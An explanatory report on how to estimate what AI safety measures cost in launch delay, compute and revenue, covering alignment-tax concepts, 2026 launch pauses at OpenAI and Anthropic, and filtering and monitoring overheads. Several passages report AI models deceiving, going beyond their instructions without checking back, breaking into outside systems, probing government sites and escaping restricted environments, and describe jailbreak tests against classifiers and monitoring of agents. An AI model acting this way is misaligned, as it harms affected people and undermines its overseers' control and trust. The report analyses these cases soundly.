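# Estimating what an AI safety measure costs in delay, compute and revenue

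## What counts as the cost of a safety measure?

The cost of an AI safety measure is what a developer gives up by taking it: time before launch, computing power, some of the model's usefulness, or income. A safety measure is any step that a developer takes to make a model less dangerous and would not have taken for commercial reasons alone. Companies, legislators and researchers disagree about which measures cost too much, and their figures are estimates because each one compares what happened with what might have happened instead.

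### From training run to customer

Most of these arguments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers make them in stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they run this data through the model, which learns broad knowledge of language and the world. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is a poor assistant, so developers use post-training to make it useful. Staff show it good answers, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and they alternate training with tests until the model meets their specification. Post-training needs less compute (the chips and running time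 used to train, test and serve models) than pretraining, but it takes a lot of human labour.

Developers then connect the model to a chat window, web search and other software, and sell access to the public or to companies that build their own products on it. Every time a customer asks a question, the developer runs the trained model to produce an answer. This is called inference, and it uses compute for as long as the product has users.

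Safety measures can be applied at any of these stages, and the stage largely determines the kind of cost. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data takes staff time and may leave the model knowing less. Training a model to refuse certain requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Testing for dangerous abilities before release may delay the launch, and a filter that screens questions and answers adds some compute to every exchange. These costs are already part of ordinary business. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

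### Compared with what?

The cost of a safety measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so an estimator needs a baseline that describes the second case. Suppose a model finishes pretraining in week 0 and goes on sale in week 12, after post-training and tests that include a good deal of safety work. How much of those 12 weeks counts as delay due to safety depends on the baseline.

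| What the developer would have done without the safety work | Launch | Delay due to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sold the base model as it stood | Week 0 | 12 weeks |
| Finished only the post-training that customers want anyway | Week 7 | 5 weeks |
| Finished that, then waited for the chips to serve the model | Week 10 | 2 weeks |

Every row describes the same events. If the chips were due in week 10, the delay is two weeks, but an outsider would rarely know this. If large customers had insisted on the same tests before buying, the tests would not count as a safety measure under the definition above.

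Baselines for a model's quality are just as hard to define. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the simplest method, which is to subtract the model's score after safety training from the pretrained model's score on the same general tests. But general tests seldom contain anything that would trigger a safeguard. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) therefore used harmless questions that look dangerous, and compared each safety-trained model with a copy from which they had erased the internal pattern that produces refusals. That copy may differ from a model that never had safety training, so the researchers also repeated the safety training from scratch on matched models as a check.

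### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax", or "safety tax", is the common name for the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally useful one built without the safety work. (Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what people intend.) The idea is older than the term. In *aligning adds time* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and the other cutting every corner. He argued that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He gave ordinary engineering reasons: a careful team builds extra parts, tests for longer, waits for more approvals and has to turn down quick solutions that its rival can use.

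The earliest use of the phrase recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* is from a talk that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave in San Francisco in August 2019. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea and described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, Christiano saw two ways of dealing with it: persuading companies and governments to accept it, or doing research to reduce it. The same entry describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning a system destroys all its usefulness. It also calls the word "tax" misleading because the term covers developers' time, compute and lost performance as well as money.

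In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured how a very light safety intervention changed model performance. The intervention was a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Removing the prompt gave them an unusually clean baseline, the same model on the same problems. On two sets of Python programming problems, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough gauge of its size). They therefore headed these results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size. Changing that test's formatting moved scores far more than the prompt did, so small differences of this kind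 are weak evidence. Askell and colleagues added that heavier interventions might well reduce performance.

Some researchers use "alignment tax" to mean only the drop in test scores, while *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of putting a technique into practice. A near-zero alignment tax in a technical paper may therefore leave out delay, staff and the expense of serving the model.

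### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted the costs of a safety measure into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post available by January 2023.

A performance tax is any loss in an aligned model's performance compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained with human feedback to follow instructions. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data back in. Leike also proposed measuring such losses by how much extra inference compute the aligned model needs to match the baseline. If the developer has to generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only for one task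 in ten, the three extra runs average out to a 30% tax. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the original run as part of the tax.) This conversion works only where more compute restores the lost performance. It doesn't work for a model that always refuses a certain harmless request, because every additional answer will also be a refusal.

Development taxes are the effort and expense of the alignment work itself, such as researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3.

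The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 that took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could reuse code and data to produce a fairly good model within three. These figures use the baseline in the first row of the table above. Much of the nine months went into making a model that people would want to pay for. Leike reports that human raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Only part of the nine months can therefore count as a cost of safety, and Leike does not say how much.

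AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar division for competing projects, distinguishing a safe design's ability to compete on date, cost and performance.

### Which part of the cost, and whose

The fall from nine months to three reflects the difference between one-off and recurring costs. A developer can reuse its feedback software for the next model, but a filter at inference adds a cost to every question. Leike thought that most of InstructGPT's development cost would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so that part should shrink as a share of the total when models grow. Developers may have to bear it again, however, because he expected today's alignment techniques to fail on sufficiently capable models, which would then need new infrastructure.

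One-off costs also make the average cost of a safety measure differ from its marginal cost. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a testing laboratory and then $1 million on testing each model. After five models it has spent $15 million, so it could accurately report that safety testing costs $3 million a model, even though skipping the test on the sixth would save only $1 million. Percentages can also mislead when the starting amount is small. In one of Leike's illustrations, alignment work starts at 1% of a new system's development cost, and a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%.

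Users bear some of the cost of a safety measure, and that part shows up in the developer's accounts only if they leave or pay less. Yoon and colleagues had an AI judge compare answers from four safety-trained models with answers from their unaligned copies, in English and five other languages, and counted how often the unaligned answer was more helpful. In most cases, speakers of the other languages lost more than English speakers did. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss, and many answers were just less informative. A small measured loss can also mislead. One model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little helpfulness for some non-English speakers because its safety training was barely working in their languages. When a customer moves to a rival, the public can lose much less than the developer does, because the developer loses the whole sale while the customer still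 has a model, perhaps one nearly as good.

### Counting a loss once

Leike notes that each day of delay has a commercial opportunity cost if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same time, staff or compute. If a product would have brought in $2 million a day after expenses, and none of the missed sales come back later, a 30-day launch delay loses the developer $60 million. Listing the 30 days and the $60 million as separate costs would count the same loss twice.

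Double counting also happens in less obvious places. If a developer spends extra inference compute to restore a model's former quality, the estimate should include either the compute or the lost quality, but not both. Similarly, it should count engineers' time either as their salaries or as the value of the feature they would otherwise have built. Fees to outside testers should be added to the $60 million, along with the later revenue lost from customers who signed with a rival during the delay and stayed there. Purchases that customers only postponed should be subtracted.

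### Close rivals

The size of the cost matters most to a developer whose competitors are not far behind. Leike argues that if several companies have equally capable pretrained models, customers who care about a particular ability will move to whichever company has not sacrificed any of it. Switching is easy for businesses that use a model through an API, and he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. He adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, had already made the general point that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Estimating how many customers would leave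 is a separate task, for which economists have models of competing products.

What a safety measure costs a developer depends heavily on whether its competitors adopt it too. If only one developer adds a filter that raises its running costs by 10%, it must charge more than its competitors or earn less. If its competitors add the filter too, it still pays for the extra compute, but its customers have much less reason to switch. An estimate that assumes only one company adopts the measure will therefore tend to overstate what each company would lose under a rule that binds them all.

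The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone. The first group includes maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse. Earlier versions presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out. Anthropic says it will not commit to these measures alone because, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

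An appendix lists promises by Anthropic that depend on what competitors do. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay a model. To apply this promise, Anthropic has to estimate the competitor's costs as well as its own, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether such conditions hold.

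## How much later does a model launch because of a safety measure?

Six weeks of safety work can delay a launch by six weeks, two weeks or not at all, depending on what else the developer still had to finish before it could sell the model. Estimating the delay requires a date when the model would have gone on sale without the measure, which outsiders usually have to infer from limited evidence.

### Critical path and slack

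Some launch tasks cannot start until others end. Project planners call the longest chain of such tasks the critical path, because it sets the launch date. A task off that path has slack, the time it can overrun before it moves the launch. To estimate the delay from a safety measure, the estimator finds the critical path in the launch plan without the measure, then subtracts the slack that path leaves for the safety work from the time the work takes.

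Suppose a company finishes post-training a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 29 March, as soon as the chips that will serve customers arrive. The company then adds a six-week test for dangerous abilities, which runs from 1 March to 12 April. The test delays the launch by only two weeks, because the company would have spent the first four weeks waiting for chips anyway.

In general, safety work that takes *d* weeks and has *s* weeks of slack delays the launch by *d* − *s* weeks, or not at all if *s* is larger. Speeding up the work helps only until it fits within the slack. If the company had four weeks of slack and cut its test from six weeks to four, it would remove the whole delay, and cutting the test to three weeks would not move the launch any earlier.

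The delays from separate measures cannot simply be added together. If the company also ran a five-week test alongside the six-week one, the launch would still slip by two weeks, and dropping the six-week test would save only one week. Two three-week tests that have to run one after the other would delay the launch by two weeks, even though either alone would fit within the four weeks of slack. A company that estimates the delay from one measure should therefore state which other measures it assumes are in place.

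Uncertainty about how long a test will take makes the expected delay longer. Suppose the first four weeks of testing don't delay the launch. The test takes two weeks if the model passes and ten if it fails and needs retraining, and both outcomes are equally likely. The average length is still six weeks. But a pass delays nothing and a failure delays the launch by six weeks, so the average delay is three weeks, compared with two weeks for a test that always takes six.

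There may also be no slack. If the same engineers run the test and set up the chips, they can't do both at once. A short pause may also delay the launch by more than its own length, for instance if a team loses its reserved time on a cluster of chips and has to wait for the next opening. Except in such cases, safety work can delay a launch by at most the time it takes.

### Evidence for the missing date

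The developer's own schedule is the best evidence of when a model would have launched without the safety measure, since it lists the other tasks as well as the date. But software plans tend to slip. If a company's earlier launches came three weeks after the planned date for ordinary reasons, an estimator should subtract about three weeks from the apparent delay. Outsiders mostly learn of these schedules through leaks, which usually include the date but not the task list.

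A company's usual release rhythm is public, but it is a useful baseline for estimating delay only if the releases are regular and alike. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed about three weeks later, and that OpenAI meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. With so few releases, the normal gap could reasonably be either three weeks or the four to eight weeks planned between the two Astra models. This baseline also misses the delay from any safety work that the company does for every model, because the earlier gaps already include it.

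Rivals' launches give some idea of what was technically possible by a given date. But when all developers slow down together, comparing their launches shows no delay. This was a problem in autumn 2026, when AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described a broader push within the industry to hold back increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

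### Late launches in Europe

Comparing one product's launch dates across countries may better isolate the effect of local rules, because the developer has already built and tested the model. However, most of the well-known examples come from the European Union, and those delays had a mix of causes.

Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and to users in the EU on 13 July, sixteen weeks later. Much of that gap had nothing to do with European rules, because Google did not extend Bard to most of the world until 10 May, nine weeks before the EU launch. Google had planned to launch in the EU in the middle of June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's use of personal data in the EU, then objected that it had not received the company's privacy assessment. Compared with Google's plan, regulation delayed the launch by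 about four weeks. That may be an overestimate, since the July release also added dozens of languages and opened Bard in Brazil, where EU law does not apply.

Apple's case allows a better test because the relevant duties of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, applied to iPhones but not to Macs. In June 2024 Apple said the law would keep its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones that year. American iPhones got the features in October 2024 and European ones around the start of April 2025, about five months later. Macs in the EU could run the features from October, in American English. This difference is good evidence that the law, or Apple's response to it, held back the iPhone release. But Apple added German, French, Italian and Spanish only in the April update, and it did so worldwide. A customer in Berlin who wanted the features in German would have waited until April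 even without the law, so the law added almost no delay for that customer.

OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Britain and Switzerland, which are not in the EU, also had to wait. OpenAI was also short of capacity and closed Sora to new accounts soon after the launch.

None of these gaps measures the delay caused by an AI safety rule. The laws shown to have affected the launches concerned privacy and competition, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025, after all three launches. Regulation can clearly delay a launch by weeks or months, but attributing the whole gap between two countries to regulation will usually overestimate its effect.

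### Bounds for recent cases

Even when a developer keeps its launch schedule secret, an outsider can put bounds on the delay. The upper bound is the whole period in which safety work could have held the model back. The lower bound is that period minus the longest time that other causes, such as a chip shortage, could have held the model back anyway, given the evidence.

| What was held up | Possible cause | Lower bound | Upper bound |
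|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, released March 2023 | Safety work after August 2022 | Zero | About 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, released September 2026 | Testing and security work from 7 August | More than zero | Just under 4 weeks |
| OpenAI models in training, late September 2026 | Training pause | Zero | About 6 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Hold on release | Close to zero | Just under 7 weeks |
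| Anthropic's next model | Later start of pretraining | Zero | About 13 weeks, more if extended |

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the company had spent more than six months on evaluations, outside testing and tests for dangerous abilities before the release. This work may have delayed the launch by six months, but his statement alone doesn't establish that.

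In its launch announcement for GPT-4, OpenAI said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model using lessons from adversarial testing and ChatGPT. It credited this work with making GPT-4 more factual, easier to steer and better at refusing. Customers pay for accuracy and control, so OpenAI would have done much of this work even without any concern for safety.

OpenAI also suddenly had a mass-market product to run after it launched ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022. Microsoft was building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and began letting the public try it in February 2023, five weeks before GPT-4's official launch. When GPT-4 went on sale, OpenAI expected a severe shortage of capacity and limited how many messages subscribers could send. A shortage of chips may therefore have held up the launch for part of the time.

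Seven months is an upper bound on the delay from safety work, because a company could have saved all of it only by selling the raw base model. Jan Leike estimated in the same period that OpenAI could turn a pretrained model into a fairly good product within three months, which suggests a tighter bound. If most of those three months went into making the model useful, about four remain to be explained by the safety work, Bing, the chip shortage and the greater difficulty of a larger model. The lower bound remains zero.

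### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety policy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives these two developments as the reasons for slowing down. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that rewards good outputs) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued.

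We can't infer the length of Astra's delay from the two-week figure. OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it would stop any Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. It launched the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, so there probably was a delay. The measures announced on 7 August could have delayed the launch by at most 27 days, though the aftermath of the July break-in may have held the model up before then.

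*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause in training would affect later ones. This fits the logic of the critical path, because a model that is nearly ready needs little further training, while one planned for the following year can't be finished without it. So the August pause probably mainly affects launches whose planned dates nobody outside OpenAI knows. The article also reports that online commenters suspect laboratories might use safety as an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened. If the run was in trouble, OpenAI would have lost some of that time even without the pause.

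The September pause was much shorter. OpenAI decided to pause training within hours of a disclosure on Friday 25 September about its agents' behaviour on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which links the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. A model in training then lost at most six days, plus any time needed to restart, and may have lost none if its developers had data to prepare or results to analyse.

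Counting only the days of the pause may understate the delay. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training, and if that makes later runs slower or harder to run, the delay will keep growing after the pause. The company also told Condon's agency that it expected to "hit pause" again.

### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

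News outlets variously wrote that OpenAI had shelved, cancelled or delayed GPT-6.1. If it was cancelled, it has no launch date to compare with the plan, but an estimator can still measure how long customers waited for the next improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra had arrived by 17 November, when Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported on it in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Customers therefore waited at most 47 days longer than planned if OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 on 1 October, or at most 17 days longer if the planned date was 31 October.

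These bounds don't show how GPT-6.2 came about. If OpenAI had always meant to launch it in November, the hold removed one release and didn't change the later schedule. If GPT-6.2 is largely a repaired GPT-6.1, or if the repairs took staff away from work on later models, the later launches may have been delayed too. The training pause overlaps with the same weeks, so adding its six days to the hold could count some time twice.

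Safety may also account for only part of the wait. Gangwar writes that OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. An assistant that deceives its users and does things they did not ask for is a poor product for that purpose, so a company with no interest in safety might also have held it back for a few weeks. Only the time beyond what a company would have spent fixing the product for commercial reasons counts as delay due to a safety measure.

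### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers someone would need to copy the model), and that no incident had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

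The six-week delay was to the start of pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats it as a delay to the model's release, but the passages quoted there describe release delays separately. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, "pushing back some model launches", until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei did not say in those passages how long either step lasted. A customer waiting for a finished model in December may well have been delayed more by the work on filters than by the pretraining decision.

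If pretraining is on the critical path and every later stage takes as long as before, starting six weeks late will delay the next model's launch by the full six weeks. The late start could even be about 13 weeks, since "from November to January" could mean from the first day of November to the last day of January. But Anthropic's researchers did not stop work. If they used the time to prepare data or find a more efficient training method, a run that starts six weeks late may finish only three weeks late, or on time. The late start also might not delay the launch at all if the launch turns out to depend on something else, such as chips or the misuse filters.

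A commenter called Archimedes raised a more basic objection under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks and chips on post-training them anyway. In that case the pause's true length is six weeks minus the time pretraining would have stopped without it.

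Amodei's wording counts against the strongest version of this objection, since "delayed" implies that the run had been scheduled. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Anthropic had also been a listed company since 19 November, which makes it riskier to mislead investors (its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement). But the objection could hold even if Anthropic was honest. The company could have planned to start the run in late November, postponed it in good faith, and then found plenty of useful post-training for the idle chips. Two internal records would largely settle the matter: the start date planned before the decision, and a log of what the chips reserved for the run were used for in the meantime.

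### Is six weeks a lot?

Amodei argues that the delay is "very substantial" because competitors are so close to each other. He writes that the gap between leading American developers seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, or between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one.

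This is a sensible way to judge importance, but the result depends on what rivals do. If a rival is delayed by four weeks, Anthropic's six-week delay shrinks its lead by only two weeks. RogerDearnaley, commenting on the same LessWrong post, thought that OpenAI had slowed down by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. The dated pauses and the hold described above are consistent with that, but their lower bounds are too close to zero to confirm it. Amodei's comparison also assumes that the launch slips by the full six weeks.

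Measuring a delay in calendar time may understate the loss when development is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much of that progress in six weeks at the end of 2026 as it had in three months in 2025.

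### Yudkowsky's forecast

In 2017, Yudkowsky forecast much longer delays. He expected a careful project to take at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever was less. A project that would take one year if done carelessly would take at least 18 months if done carefully, and one that would take more than four years would take at least two years longer.

Six weeks is small on that scale, since it is 50% of only twelve weeks, but the two figures measure different things. Yudkowsky was comparing two whole projects from start to finish, so his estimate includes everything the careful team does differently. The 2026 figures mostly measure the latest addition to a process that was already fairly careful. Anthropic measured its six weeks against its own earlier plan, which included years of accumulated safety practice, and nobody knows how fast the company would have moved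 without any of it.

Small delays can also add up over a series of models. Suppose a developer produces a new generation every 26 weeks and each generation has to wait for the one before, perhaps because the older model helps to build the newer one. A six-week hold in every cycle would make the whole series take 23% longer. Johnson reports that Anthropic plans to experiment with a recurring two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to train future ones. On the same assumptions, that would add about 8%. A single six-week hold would add only 6% to a series of four generations.

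Yudkowsky was also forecasting AI far more powerful than the systems of his day, and he thought making it safe would be unusually hard, so short pauses at companies in 2026 neither confirm nor refute his forecast. A proper test would need either the two projects he imagined, with one actually skipping the safety work, or a record of every safety task that was ever on one developer's critical path.

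## How much compute does a safety measure take, and what is that compute worth?

A filter that adds 5% to the compute needed to answer customers may use little more than 1% of a developer's chips, because most of the chips do other work. To estimate what such a measure costs, we have to count the compute it uses and work out what the developer would otherwise have done with that compute.

### Filters on questions and answers

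Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of a safety measure that uses compute on every exchange. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what content to allow or block, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. They used a language model to generate example conversations from these rules, then trained two classifiers on those conversations. One screens the user's question. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway.

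The researchers tested the system on 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Their success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the compute needed to serve the model rose by 23.7%. The classifiers also refused a few more harmless requests, which is a loss of capability rather than compute.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor with a compute overhead of about 1%. Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. A probe that takes very little compute screens every exchange, using internal activity that the main model produces anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Running the larger classifier on every exchange would have taken about 40 times as much compute as the two-stage system.

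Overhead percentages like these also depend on the size of the model being filtered. A classifier that uses a fixed amount of compute per word adds 20% to the compute of a model that uses five times as much per word, but 100% to that of a model that uses the same amount. A percentage measured on a company's largest model will therefore be too low for its smaller ones.

### Filtering the training data

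A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, which adds no compute when the model answers customers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. Their filter also had two stages. A simple program searched every document for a list of terms connected with biological threats, and documents without those terms went straight into the training data. A small language model then screened the rest for removal. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

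A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a word and about six to train on it. If a classifier with *n* parameters reads a fraction *f* of the data, and the main model has *N* parameters, the overhead as a share of training compute is *f* × *n* ÷ (3*N*). A classifier with 0.4 billion parameters that read everything would add 1.9% to the training compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. If it read only one document in ten, it would add 0.2%. These percentages would be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same data.

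This percentage leaves out the compute needed to find out whether a filter works. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered data to compare them. A developer that did this at full scale would double its training bill, so it would probably test the filter on small models and accept some uncertainty about the large one. Once it has a good filter, it can reuse the cleaned data for later models.

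### When only some tasks need an expensive check

Two-stage checks make it possible to use very expensive safeguards at a modest overall cost. Suppose a cheap screen adds a fraction *c* to the compute of every task, and a fraction *f* of the compute goes to tasks that need a second check. If the second check uses *k* times as much compute as the task itself, the blended overhead is:

overhead = *c* + *f* × *k*

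Suppose a screen adds 1% to the compute a task uses, and a second check takes 100 times as much compute as the task but runs on only 0.1% of the work. The second check adds 10% on average, so the total overhead is 11%. Running the second check on all the work would add 10,000%.

But *f* is easy to underestimate, because it should be a fraction of compute, not of tasks, and dangerous tasks may be unusually long. If the 0.1% of tasks that need the second check use ten times as much compute as the average task, *f* is about 1% and the overhead rises to about 100%.

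False alarms can have an equally large effect. Suppose one task in 10,000 is dangerous, and the first screen catches all of these but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. Almost every task that reaches the second check will be harmless, and the second check alone will again roughly double the compute used. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the second check would add only about 11%. Developers can therefore often save more compute by improving the first screen than by making the second check more efficient.

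Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents gives some idea of realistic values for *f*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that one system checks the agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The company flags between 0.1% and 0.2% of agent activity for a closer look. If the closer look used as much compute as the activity itself, it would add only 0.1–0.2% to the agents' compute, and if it used ten times as much, it would add 1–2%. Unless the closer look uses far more compute than this, the compute used by the whole system depends mostly on the screen that runs on everything.

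### Safety's share of a company's compute

Overheads for individual safety measures don't include safety research, such as experiments on making a model honest or detecting when it isn't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure would normally exclude filters on customers' questions, because they run on the compute that serves customers.

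The share of compute spent on safety is a poor measure of effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine AI agents spent a total of 800 hours on a safety research problem. The agents used about $18,000 of compute and closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week. Dozens of such projects would cost a tiny fraction of the budget of a company that spends billions on chips.

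Compute use in a single week can also be unrepresentative. If safety research uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and the company then starts a training run that uses another 50, safety's share falls from 6% to 4% even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed.

The result also depends on how staff label each job. Testing whether a new model deceives its users, for example, could reasonably count as safety work or as ordinary product testing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a standard labelling procedure. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, along with its chip-hours, the chip type, the person or customer who ran it, the model and the data. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. Outsiders could then compare one company's share with another's,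 which is risky while each company labels jobs by its own rules. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor measurements like its 6%.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute, pledging to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people. That sounds much larger than 6%. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to do the work, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist.

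The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while OpenAI's total compute kept growing. The pledge also didn't make clear how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. The table assumes, for illustration, that total compute doubles every year.

| Year of the pledge | Share of that year's compute, if the team gets a fifth of the 2023 chips for all four years | Share, if it gets a twentieth of the 2023 chips each year |
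|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four together | 5.3% | 1.3% |

On the less generous reading, keeping the promise would have taken little more than 1% of OpenAI's compute.

The team apparently got less compute than that promise implied. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved it the same month, less than a year after announcing it. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never given it anything close to 20%. They also said people at the company disagreed about what the 20% meant. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what safety research costs, because OpenAI probably never supplied most of the promised compute. But the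 refusals suggest that managers thought the chips were worth more elsewhere.

### What a point of research compute is worth

Chips that would otherwise stand idle cost a safety team almost nothing to use. At a company that is short of chips, though, each hour of safety compute means an hour less of something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a method for pricing that hour. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a developer's compute among three uses: capability research, which produces better models, safety research and serving customers. The three shares add up to 100%, so safety research can grow only if research or customers give something up. (Below, "research" alone means capability research.)

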